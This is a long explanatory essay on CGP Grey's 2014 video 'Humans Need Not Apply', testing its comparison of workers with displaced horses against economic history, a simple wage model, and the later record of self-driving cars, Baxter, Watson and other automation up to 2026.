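# "Humans Need Not Apply": CGP Grey's 2014 video and the comparison of workers with horses

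## The video, its argument and its audience

"Humans Need Not Apply" is a 15-minute video about automation and employment that CGP Grey published on YouTube on 13 August 2014. Grey compares people facing thinking machines with horses just before the arrival of the car, and concludes that machines will leave a large part of the population with no work that anyone will pay for. The title plays on "Irish need not apply", a phrase that employers reputedly put in job postings in the nineteenth century, according to Daily Quiddity (2017).

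CGP Grey is the working name of an American who lives in the United Kingdom. He has degrees in physics and sociology, and taught physics in London before he began making explanatory videos, in which he never shows his face. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, traced his reputation to a five-minute video from 2011 on the difference between the United Kingdom, Great Britain and England. By 2014 he had a large following and funded his work through the crowdfunding site Subbable.

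Grey normally makes a video because a subject interests him, but he had another reason for this one. He explained it ten years later in *Is AI Still Doom?* (Grey and Hurley, 2024), an episode of Cortex, the podcast he hosts with Myke Hurley. In 2014 he could see a kind of automation coming that hardly anyone seemed to be discussing, he recalled, and he wanted to make something that would be "part of the public conversation". He put the physical machines first because viewers could look at them, but he cared most about the second half, which he aimed at people who worked at a computer and thought automation was somebody else's problem. Hurley, who had been one of them, remembered watching the video in 2014 and saying that it was really good, and that machines would never take his job.

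Grey usually draws stick figures, but he used stock footage for this video, mostly for practical reasons. He worked alone and could not face animating fifteen minutes, which was then a very long video by his standards.

### The argument

Grey starts with what he calls mechanical muscles, the machines people have built for thousands of years to replace physical work. He thinks they have been good for people because they freed them to specialise and raised living standards. But he worries about mechanical minds, machines that replace mental work. He tells viewers who feel they have heard this before, "You may think we've been here before, but we haven't," a line that Vice quoted on the day of release.

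Grey then imagines two horses talking in the early 1900s, in a passage that a commenter copied out in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply*. One is afraid that the new engines will make horses unnecessary. The other cheerfully replies that everything so far has made life easier, since horses no longer have to carry the mail from coast to coast or go into battle. City jobs are comfortable and there are more of them every year, it says, and if the car does catch on, there will be new jobs for horses that no horse can yet imagine. Grey says that the horse population peaked in 1915 and then fell, and that no law of economics guarantees that "better technology makes more better jobs for horses". He adds that the idea sounds foolish when said aloud about horses, but that people think it sounds about right when it is said about humans.

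The comparison with horses is a counterexample to the rule that technology has always brought new work and so always will. The rule held for horses for a long time, then failed. This shows that it is not a law, but not that it will fail for people. To show that, Grey needs to know why it failed for horses and whether the same cause now affects people.

Grey argues that horses are out of work because little is left for a horse to do "that pays for its housing and hay" (as Roggeveen quotes the narration), not because they became lazy. Hay and housing are the horse's upkeep, the least its work must earn for anyone to keep it. Once an engine does the same work for less, the horse is not worth feeding, however strong and willing it is. Grey expects many "bright, perfectly capable humans" to end up in that position.

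Grey spends most of the video on machines that he offers as proof that the process has begun. The video's credits include an automated container port, warehouse robots, a hospital pharmacy robot, an automatic coffee kiosk and a machine that folds towels. His main examples are Baxter, a robot that can learn many tasks; self-driving cars; and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Grey then turns to office work and the professions. He says that programs already do most of the trading on the stock market and have turned the floor of the New York exchange into little more than a television set. Software drafts newspaper reports and does paperwork for lawyers. He tells anyone who is counting on creativity, "you're not that special", and reveals that a program composed the background music.

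Near the end of the video, Grey lists American occupations from largest to smallest. Barker, in *Humans Need Not Apply*, noted that the first relatively new one is computer programmer, in 33rd place. The 32 occupations above it make up about 45% of the workforce, and Grey thinks machines could take them all. So the new work that was supposed to replace the old has so far employed rather few people.

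Jason Kottke's blog post *Humans need not apply* reduced the argument to two premises, that technology improves faster than biology can and that "economics always wins", and the conclusion that "automation is inevitable". This is a fair summary of the tone, but it leaves out Grey's qualifications, which affect what would refute him. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* quotes him as saying that mechanical minds will push people out of the economy "not immediately, not everywhere, but in large enough numbers and soon enough" to cause a huge problem for a society that has not prepared. The video's final line refers only to "most jobs". Horses lost nearly all their work, so the comparison is more drastic than the forecast it supports. Showing that nurses or plumbers will keep their jobs would therefore not refute Grey. The forecast is also hard to refute because "soon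 enough" has no date attached.

Part of the difficulty is the narrated form, in which a casual aside sounds as confident as a considered prediction. Grey said on Cortex that a narrator can't easily signal how sure he is of each claim without becoming tedious.

Grey describes automation as inevitable, not bad, and as a tool "to produce abundance for little effort", a phrase quoted in The Watchers' *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014). He closes by asking, without proposing an answer, what to do when large numbers of people are unemployable through no fault of their own. In effect, he is asking how to share what machines produce. If machines produce plenty and most people no longer earn wages, those people need some other claim on the output.

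Laid out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. A good enough substitute can make a worker not worth employing, however able and willing the worker is.
2. Such substitutes for human work, including mental work, had arrived by 2014.
3. New jobs will not absorb the people whom the machines displace.
4. Therefore large numbers of people will become unemployable.

The horse comparison is mainly relevant to premise 1. It also somewhat supports premise 3, since the cheerful horse was relying on new jobs that never came. It is irrelevant to premise 2, which depends on what Baxter and the other technologies in the video could actually do.

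### Technological unemployment and the usual reply

Grey predicts what economists call technological unemployment, a lasting loss of work because machines do what people were once paid to do. John Maynard Keynes made the term famous in 1930, but the fear is older. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, begins with the Luddites, the English textile workers who protested against spinning frames and power looms in the 1810s.

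The standard reply, as a writer for the World Economic Forum (2015) roughly put it, is that firms adopt a machine only if it lowers their costs. Lower costs bring lower prices, so customers have money left to spend on other things, and that spending creates demand for the workers whom the machine displaces. Anyone who overlooks this commits the lump of labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to be done, so that every task a machine takes leaves one fewer for people.

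Grey's argument does not require the amount of work to be fixed. He can agree that it will grow and add that machines will do the new work as well. The writer for the World Economic Forum saw the same gap in the standard reply, and complained that economists writing on the history of these fears had left out "peak horse". The reasoning about costs and spending applies just as well to horses. Extra spending creates work for someone or something, but not necessarily for those who have just lost their jobs. Economists therefore need a further reason for thinking that people are better placed than horses were, and they have offered several.

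### Earlier horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses decades before Grey, in "The Distribution of Work and Income", a 1982 article in *Scientific American*. He expected computers and robots to reduce the role of labour much as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses on farms. Like Grey at the end of the video, Leontief also considered how people would get an income when production needed less of their work.

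The economic historian Gregory Clark made the comparison in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), observing that there was always some wage at which Britain's working horses could have stayed employed, but that it had fallen too low to pay for their feed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used horses again in *Superintelligence*, which came out in Britain a few weeks before the video. He stressed that carriages and ploughs had made horses more useful before cars and tractors replaced them.

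Grey's line about housing and hay closely resembles Clark's about feed. That may be coincidence, since anyone who asks why people stopped keeping horses will soon think of the cost of keeping them. The video's credits, as reproduced on HN Theater, list robots, footage and music, but no economist.

### The audience

Elmer-DeWitt reported that the video had 1.5 million views by the morning of Sunday 17 August 2014, four days after its release. Wikipedia's article on the video put the figure at over 17 million in August 2025, and by June 2026 it had passed 18 million. Grey and Hurley believe it was the channel's most popular video for a long time, until one about traffic overtook it.

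Grey has also changed the video's title several times, and every new title mentions horses. It became "Humans Are Becoming Horses", then "Automation: How Humans Became Horses", then "Humans Are Becoming Horses" again. Another later title is "What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us". The original title stated the video's conclusion, but the later ones introduce the analogy before the viewer starts watching.

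Business Insider, Slate, Forbes, the Independent and others covered the video within a week, mostly with admiration and some alarm. Roggeveen, at the Lowy Institute in Sydney, called it terrifying. Elmer-DeWitt found it "disturbingly persuasive". Colin Lecher of The Verge thought the ending might be too pessimistic but accepted the thesis. Much of this coverage retold the argument but did little to test it. That same month, however, the economist David Autor argued in a paper for a Federal Reserve symposium that machines would not replace human workers because, as MIT News summarised it, they lack the human ability to reason.

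People in several professions shared the video with their colleagues. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog for academic publishers, posted it with a joke about the two horses in *Luddite Horses and Why Your Job May Soon Cease to Exist* (2014). The American Alliance of Museums' *Futurist Friday* assigned it to museum staff. AI4K12's *Humans Need Not Apply*, an entry in a catalogue of classroom material, recommends it for middle school and up and calls it "only a little dated now".

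Viewers also immediately took up the question that Grey had left open. In *Humans Need Not Apply*, a post on the technology site Slashdot that drew 304 comments, Fernhout reported that people on Reddit were already proposing a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Martin Ford, who had been warning of mass unemployment from automation since his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, praised the video as one of the best explanations he had seen. But in his post *The Robot Revolution and Jobs*, Ford (2014) soon added a second video because Grey's "doesn't focus on solutions".

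It is much harder to establish how far all this changed anyone's mind, because view counts don't measure persuasion. The best evidence of influence is Grey's own report on Cortex that strangers at conferences bring up this video surprisingly often, and always tell him it was where they first met the idea of technological unemployment or first took it seriously. His report is believable, and this is the effect he had hoped for, but it covers only people who liked the video enough to tell him so.

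The timing makes the video's effect even harder to isolate. Grey remembers the idea as not yet being in the public mind. Ford, writing a week after the release, thought that concern had been "going mainstream" for about a year. He cited an Oxford study of September 2013 on how many American jobs could be automated, and a recent Pew survey in which about half of the experts expected significant harm to employment. Both may be right, because specialists can debate an idea well before most people have heard of it. But people who began to worry about automation in late 2014 could have been influenced by sources other than the video.

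People were still arguing about the comparison with horses years later. In March 2021 a reader of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pasted the whole passage about the two horses into a discussion of a different essay, in reply to the claim that new jobs always appear. Another reader called the metaphor very misleading because horses had never been workers, only tools that workers used, and a long quarrel followed.

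## Why horses lost their work, and whether people could

For most of the industrial era, the number of horses grew as machines improved. Census takers counted 4.9 million horses and mules on American farms in 1850 and 25.2 million in 1920, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Equine 2005 Part II* (2007). Railways spread across the country over the same period, so the evidence supported the optimism of the horse in Grey's video.

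The 2025 essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains this growth with two English examples. The first is canals, which from about 1750 let a horse tow roughly 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart. Some observers concluded that transport would soon need far fewer horses, but cheap transport led people to ship far more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew.

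Railways were a greater threat, since the locomotive took over a job instead of making the horse better at it. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one remained by 1833. A coach owner who predicted "annihilation" in 1831 was right about coaches that competed with the trains. But horses still carried passengers and freight to the station, and trains brought much more of both. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

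American cities also grew more dependent on horses. The number of teamsters, who drove horse teams, tripled from about 120,000 in 1870 to 368,000 in 1890, according to Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job*. When horse flu spread through the northeastern states in the autumn of 1872, streetcars stopped, building work halted and saloons ran out of beer.

A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if it raises that demand. The locomotive reduced demand for horses on coach roads but raised it by more around stations, so overall it was a complement to horses.

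### A machine for nearly every task

Horses lost their work in cities first. By 1902, 97% of American streetcar track was electric, and motor vehicles soon took over most of the remaining work. The number of non-farm horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, according to figures in *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode's 2001 history of the tractor.

Farm horses kept their work longer because early tractors could do only part of it. The enormous tractors of the 1900s could plough a field but could not weed between rows of growing corn. A 1915 tractor sales booklet said that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs, which was reasonable given the tractors of the time. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, could weed between rows, and rubber tyres, which one manufacturer began fitting in 1932, let tractors take over hauling as well. By the early 1940s most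 farms no longer needed horses.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (USDA) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power (Olmstead and Rhode) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959 (horses), 1960 (tractors) | 3.0 million | 97% |

The horse population was about 70% below its peak by 1950 and at least 85% below it by 1960. Grey's date of 1915 for the peak is close enough. According to annual estimates, the number of horses on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, but the number in towns was already falling by then, so the total probably peaked a little earlier.

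Canals and railways each changed one part of the work horses did, and horses moved to the rest. The combustion engine eventually left them almost no other work. At first it could replace horses in only a few jobs, but small improvements extended it to nearly all of them, so nobody could have predicted from the tractor of 1915 how far the process would go.

### How sudden it was

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers hired by the AI company Anthropic, argued that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. In *Horses*, a short talk he gave in the summer of 2025 and published that December, he said that engines had improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and that this made no difference to horses for the first 120 years. Then, he said, 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

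DeLong's figures in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (2026) support the claim about engines. The share of a fuel's energy that steam engines turned into work rose from 0.5% around 1750 to 20% by 1900, an average gain of about 28% a decade. But Jones exaggerates how quickly the number of horses collapsed. The census count fell 60% between 1930 and 1950. He also says that 93% of the horses of 1920 had disappeared "not very long after", but the count did not fall that far until the 1970s.

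Breeding did change quickly. Olmstead and Rhode found that breeders raised fewer foals when the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising one. By the mid-1920s, six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered stallions as ten years earlier, although farms still had 22 million horses and mules. The average age of these animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

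Most displaced horses grew old on the farm and were not replaced. According to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, though the share reached nearly half by 1956. A horse population can shrink to fit the work available, but people who lose their work are still there and need an income.

Jones has a better example of sudden displacement in his own job. In 2024 he and other long-standing employees answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new staff. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was receiving 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what he put at a thousandth of his cost. As with the canals, a cheaper service greatly increased demand, but this time Claude did the extra work.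 Jones pointed out that answering questions had been only part of his job.

### Upkeep and comparative advantage

Economists call the extra output from employing one more worker, horse or machine its marginal product. In these terms, Grey's line about housing and hay means that a horse's marginal product must be worth at least its upkeep. A horse in 1950 could pull as hard as one in 1910, but its pulling added less once a tractor was available.

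Many economists think comparative advantage protects people from losing their work as horses did. Whoever gives up the least other output by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, so even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued in 2015 that comparative advantage means "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform", however capable robots become. Brad DeLong replied in *What would "peak human" look like?* that a century ago one could have written the same sentence about horses.

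The 2025 essay uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not save horses. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But in the time each takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul 10 ton-miles and the horse only 5, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

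A farmer with a horse and a tractor has 3 acres to plough each day and can rent out any spare capacity for hauling. If the tractor ploughs all 3 acres, that takes three-fifths of its day, and it can haul 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles of hauling a day, twice what it could haul itself. If hauling earns 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in 50 cents a day, so a farmer who spends 60 cents a day to keep it loses 10 cents a day.

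Comparative advantage identifies the best job for a horse, but it does not guarantee that the job earns enough to cover the horse's feed. Mokyr and his co-authors did not quite claim that it does. In a passage DeLong quotes, they wrote that some workers might need redistribution to supplement their wages. This is compatible both with everyone having a useful task and with Grey's first premise, that a worker can be able and willing and still not worth employing.

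One objection is that machines also make upkeep cheaper, as they did for horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because each horse that a tractor replaced reduced the demand for feed and freed the cropland that had fed it, about three acres. Horses also became cheaper to buy, and in 1925 a grown one cost less than half its 1915 price, adjusted for inflation. Olmstead and Rhode think this is one reason why horses and tractors coexisted for decades.

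Readers of the 2025 essay asked its author why cheaper feed had not kept horses in work. If tractors lower the price of hay as fast as they lower the price of ploughing, horses should go on breaking even. The author admitted that this was a real difficulty, and guessed that other costs had not fallen, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's own time. Olmstead and Rhode's figures support this. By 1944, tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year in looking after animals, compared with 940 million in the fields.

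For people, it matters whether machines make everything a person needs cheaper or only some of it. Cheap food and free software do little for someone who cannot pay the rent. People can also lose their jobs long before the value of their work falls below the cost of bare subsistence, since a minimum wage may require employers to pay more than that, and people may turn down such low pay if they have a better use for their time.

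### A model of the wage

The abilities of the horse and tractor are fixed in this example, but people keep getting better tools. In a comment below the essay, its author sketched a model in which human workers and machines both improve:

Y = A_h L^a K_h^(1−a) + A_r K_r

Y is total output. L is human labour, K_h is the equipment that people work with, and A_h is the productivity of the two together. K_r is machinery that works without people, and A_r is its productivity. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily human production depends on labour rather than equipment, and economists usually put it at about two-thirds.

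Investors buy whichever kind of capital earns more, so they divide their money until an extra unit earns the same either way. A unit of K_r always earns A_r. A unit of K_h earns (1−a) A_h (L/K_h)^a, which falls as each worker gets more equipment. Setting the two equal gives

K_h/L = ((1−a) A_h/A_r)^(1/a)

The better the robots are relative to people with tools, the less equipment it pays to give each worker. The wage is the marginal product of labour, a A_h (K_h/L)^(1−a), so it is proportional to A_h (A_h/A_r)^((1−a)/a). In terms of growth rates,

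wage growth = (growth of A_h − (1−a) × growth of A_r) / a

Wages hold steady only if human productivity, A_h, grows at (1−a) times the rate of robot productivity, A_r, or a third of that rate when a is two-thirds. If human productivity grows by 2% a year and robot productivity by 10%, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in 35 years. To keep wages level, human productivity would have to grow by 3.3% a year.

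In this model people become more productive every year but still lose out, because capital earns more when invested in robots. Output and the return on capital both soar. But the plus sign in the middle of the equation reflects a strong assumption, that people and robots produce the same thing. If they produced different things and customers wanted both, a large increase in robot goods could make human work more valuable. The 2% and 10% figures are only illustrative.

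### How closely machines replace people

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) rejects that assumption. A machine is a perfect substitute for a worker only if the exchange rate between them is the same in every task. An AI that replaces ten programmers would also have to replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks engines came close to this with horses because they were about 100 times better at everything, whereas AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and barely ahead at others. Even graduates and non-graduates are imperfect substitutes for each other, and people and AIs are surely less interchangeable than that. When substitution is imperfect, adding machines raises each worker's physical output, because people and machines can specialise in different tasks.

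This argument is sound as economics but doubtful as history. For decades the tractor was much better than the horse at ploughing but useless for weeding between rows. Displacement also doesn't require perfect substitution. The tractor in the example is five times as good as the horse at one job and ten times as good at the other, and it still displaces the horse. Tabarrok concedes that higher physical output does not guarantee higher wages, since the price of what people make may fall faster than their output rises.

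His more persuasive point is that people can use new technology and horses cannot. Farmers still earn a living although food has become very cheap, because a farmer can drive the tractor. In the wage model this is growth in A_h, so the outcome depends on whether A_h grows fast enough. Tabarrok says he would worry about fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which would take many jobs without adding much to growth.

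Horton argues in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse* that horses did badly because they did only one thing, exert force, and not because they were low-skilled. Low-skilled people can do many jobs. A delivery driver earning about $16 an hour could move to warehouse, office or customer service work at similar pay, and displaced drivers would spread across so many occupations that they would hardly lower wages in any of them. Horton compares accountants to the horses because an accountant earning $36 an hour has few comparable jobs to move to without retraining.

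This is a good reply if a machine only drives trucks, because drivers can move to other jobs. It is weaker if the machine also handles customer service and office paperwork, because drivers then lose those alternatives at the same time. English horses also moved to other work, from the coach road to the station yard, and this kept them employed until engines took over that work too.

In a 2015 article, DeLong gives a better explanation of why machines had not already replaced people as they had replaced horses. Every machine from the potter's wheel to the jet engine needed a human brain to control it, so machines that replaced muscle created mental work for people. This protection weakens if machines can also do the controlling, which is how Grey distinguishes mechanical minds from mechanical muscles.

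By 2026 DeLong's answer was more mixed. He was responding to the journalist Annie Lowrey, who told readers of *The Atlantic* to ask whether they were coal or a horse. Better steam engines made horses less useful, but they also got more work out of each ton of coal, which made coal worth using for more purposes and raised demand for it. DeLong expects software engineers and some doctors and designers to be like coal in the short to medium run. Over a longer period, he thinks any set of tasks may become like the work horses did, as demand for the product levels off and machines improve.

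### Owners, customers and voters

The economist Joshua Gans replied to the video in 2014, in Digitopoly's *The ownership of the machines*. He began by noting that horses were capital, not labour, so the car replaced one capital good with another. That is true, but an employer compares cost with output in either case. The distinction mainly affects who bears the loss, which fell on the owner when a horse lost value but falls on the worker when labour does.

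Gans then pointed out that people, unlike horses, are also customers. If robots can make something for less than an unemployed person thinks it is worth, it could be sold to that person profitably. He trusted that society would find a way to make such sales happen, most likely by having the government transfer money to the unemployed. Commenters answered that people may want a product without being able to pay for it. They added that no single firm gains by sustaining demand, because if it gave its former workers a dollar, they would spend most of it elsewhere. Gans's argument therefore depends on a prediction that the government will act, and even if he is right, people could have incomes without having jobs.

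He also asked why workers should not own the robots. Suppose a robot adds $100 a day, and a worker who brought one to the job would keep $60 and leave the firm $40. Owning the robot is worth $60 to the worker, who otherwise gets nothing. If the firm owned it and kept $90, that would be only $50 more than the firm would get if the worker owned it, so the worker should outbid the firm. This result depends on the firm being unable to keep the full $100, since ownership would then be worth $60 to each of them and their bids would tie.

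Gans's example was the washing machine, which usually belonged to the person who had done the washing. The commenters objected that willingness to pay depends on having money, and that households bought such machines in place of hired help. One suggested that workers could lease robots or borrow to buy them. That may work, but firms can borrow too, and a firm that owns a robot doesn't need to pay a worker to bring one.

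Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubt that people's endless wants will keep them in work, since a huge growth in demand for transport did not keep horses in work. They put more weight on people's wish to deal with other people, and on the fact that people can own capital, vote and revolt. Alaska shows how voting and owning capital could combine. Its voters approved, by two to one, a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and that paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee also cite an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth that year, so most people would have to rely more on voting than on the capital they own.

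## The machines shown as proof, and how they fared

Grey's second premise is that substitutes for human work had arrived by 2014, and his evidence is the machines in the video. But footage shows only that a machine can do a task. To replace a worker, the machine must do the task reliably and for less than the worker costs, and several of Grey's machines could not yet do that.

### Self-driving cars

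Grey called all self-driving vehicles, including warehouse carts, "autos", a name he hoped would catch on. He said that self-driving cars were "here and they work", and that they had already driven hundreds of thousands of miles in California without human intervention.

The self-driving cars in the video were Google's. Lasers, radar and cameras detected what was on the road, and software compared it with a detailed map, predicted how everything would move and chose a path. But test drivers still sat at the wheel. In its first report to California regulators, for September 2014 to November 2015, Google said that over about 424,000 miles the software gave up control or the driver took it 341 times, or roughly once every 1,240 miles.

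Google had also found that a car that drives itself most of the time is dangerous because people stop paying attention. It lent cars to employees for their commutes, and cameras inside filmed some of them climbing into the back seat. In 2014 it began designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, so the software would have to handle every situation.

That took longer than most of the industry expected. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars with self-driving hardware on the road within a year. Brooks cited a report of this forecast in *AGI Has Been Delayed* and observed that the doubts he had been voicing for over two years were becoming the common view. In October 2020 Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix.

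Waymo later grew quickly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The article said Waymo would probably reach a million a week by early 2026 if that pace held. It did not hold, and Waymo announced 500,000 in late March 2026. On 17 November a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", as FutureSearch noted. Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) reports that the service ran in 15 American cities by the end of October.

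It is harder to tell whether these taxis are cheaper than human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the cars drove 47.9% of their Californian miles in the third quarter with no rider aboard. For people who drive for ride-hailing apps, California's air regulator put the share of miles driven without a rider at about 39% in 2018. Waymo's remote staff also stepped in to help a car about four times per 100 rides. Alphabet reported a quarterly loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million for the division that includes Waymo. Some of that loss belongs to other businesses, and Alphabet does not publish Waymo's costs separately.

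The safety record is much clearer. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, and by June 2026 it had 271.3 million driverless miles to compare.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |

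Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about three. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human rate for the streets its cars use most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

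Grey based his own argument on deaths, saying that human drivers killed 40,000 people a year in the United States. That was too high for 2014, when about 33,000 people died on the roads, though the toll passed 40,000 in later years. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, three or four deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, which is too few for a firm comparison. But the cars have had so few serious crashes that it would be surprising if they turned out to be more deadly than human drivers.

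Grey was right that self-driving cars could be better than human drivers, but they weren't yet when he made the video. He also said they didn't need to be perfect, only better than us. When he reviewed the video on Cortex in August 2024, he called that claim the "wrongest thing" in it, because he had not appreciated how much people demand perfection. He thought people would rather accept a higher risk that they control than a lower one that they don't. Hurley thought the problem was that people want to hold someone responsible for a crash and can't hold a computer responsible.

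A crash in October 2023 supports them both. A car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in 2024. But Grey overcorrected that year. He said rejection of self-driving cars was growing as they came closer, and he now thought it less likely that all cars would one day drive themselves. Waymo was giving about 100,000 rides a week at the time and about 500,000 by March 2026, with a very good but imperfect record. The public seems to require cars that are much safer than the average driver, a stricter standard than Grey set in 2014 but a looser one than he set in 2024.

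Taxis are also only a small part of the work he had in mind. Grey counted 3 million driving jobs in the United States and 70 million in the world. He got the world figure by scaling up the American one, so he assumed that other countries employ as many drivers per head. He also ignored the lower wages elsewhere, which make it harder for machines to be cheaper than drivers. Truck drivers make up more of the American total than taxi drivers do. In spring 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one.

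### Baxter and other robots

Baxter was a two-armed robot with a screen for a face. Rethink Robotics, a Boston company that Brooks had co-founded, began selling it in 2012 for $22,000. At the time, most factory robots worked inside cages and needed a specialist to program every movement. Baxter had springs in its joints that gave way when it bumped into someone, so it could work next to people. To train it, a worker took hold of its wrist, moved the arm to an object and then to wherever the object should go, and pressed a button to confirm each step. Grey said that Baxter learned by watching, which overstated its abilities.

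Grey cared about Baxter because it could learn many tasks, which made it a general-purpose robot. Computers had become cheap and powerful once the same machine could do any job with a change of software, and he expected robots to do the same. Vice repeated the comparison on the day the video was released and predicted that robots would become cheap and capable of almost anything within "the next few decades."

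Grey admitted that Baxter was slow, but argued that it ran on pennies' worth of electricity an hour and that a robot working at a tenth of a person's speed is still a bargain if it costs a hundredth as much. This leaves out the price of the robot. Over three years of single shifts, or about 6,000 hours, Baxter's $22,000 price comes to $3.67 an hour. The federal minimum wage was $7.25, so Baxter had to work at just over half the speed of a minimum-wage worker to pay for itself, before any repairs. If it ran day and night for three years, it would cost 84 cents an hour and break even at about 12% of human speed, still slightly more than a tenth.

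The springs that made Baxter safe also made it imprecise, and many factories needed more speed and accuracy than it could offer. Rethink brought out a more precise one-armed robot in 2015, but closed in October 2018 after a buyer for the company withdrew. Similar robots continued to sell, and by the end of 2020 the Danish company Universal Robots had sold 50,000 arms that could also work beside people and be taught a movement by hand.

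Warehouse robots succeeded because they had a simpler job. Amazon's basic model is a low cart that slides under a set of shelves and carries it to a person, who picks out the item. In 2012, Amazon bought the company that invented the cart, and in July 2025 it announced its millionth robot. On Cortex, Grey said automated warehouses were the part of his prediction about autos that had fully come true. Unlike Waymo in San Francisco, a warehouse owner can clear the floor of people, mark it for the robots and standardise the shelves.

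General-purpose robots have taken longer. In November 2025 the Californian company Figure reported that its human-shaped robots had spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, or about 72 an hour. The work was useful, but it was only one task, and Baxter's selling point had been that it could change tasks.

### Watson as a doctor

Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a huge store of text for possible answers, scoring each in many ways and buzzing in if the best score was high enough. Grey said *Jeopardy!* was a side project, and that Watson's real job was to become the best doctor in the world. He said it was already giving guidance on lung cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a hospital in New York.

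Doctors at that hospital were largely training Watson, often with invented patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. By then MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, had shelved its own Watson project after spending $62 million without using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

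*Jeopardy!* was poor preparation for medicine. Each clue has one agreed answer, which someone has usually written down. Patients' records are full of gaps and abbreviations, and good doctors can disagree about the best treatment, so a program often has no agreed answers to learn from.

Grey had also said in passing that people would one day have a doctor on their phone. He mentioned on Cortex that he had consulted Claude about several serious medical matters that year and valued its opinion. He did not say the same of ChatGPT. OpenAI said in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

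But people can still fail to get the right answer from a chatbot that asks questions. Researchers at Oxford led by Andrew Bean gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. When the chatbots received the full description directly, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. The chatbot users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a medical chatbot on a phone still has to get the relevant details from the patient.

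### Law, trading, news and music

Some of the less famous software was already doing what Grey described. During the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, each side may have to search millions of emails for the few that matter. Lawyers marked a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learned from it which of the remaining documents to show them first. An American federal judge had approved this method in 2012. Language models have since extended it by letting lawyers describe in ordinary words what to look for. They also brought a new kind of error, and in 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

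Grey made a stronger claim about the stock market, saying that the programs doing most of the trading had "taught themselves to trade stocks", as Fortune (2014) reported. Fast automated trading programs accounted for about half of American share trading at the time, but people had designed most of their strategies, even if the programs tuned the details and placed orders without human approval. Human traders had left the exchange floor because computers could match buyers and sellers, which doesn't require machine learning.

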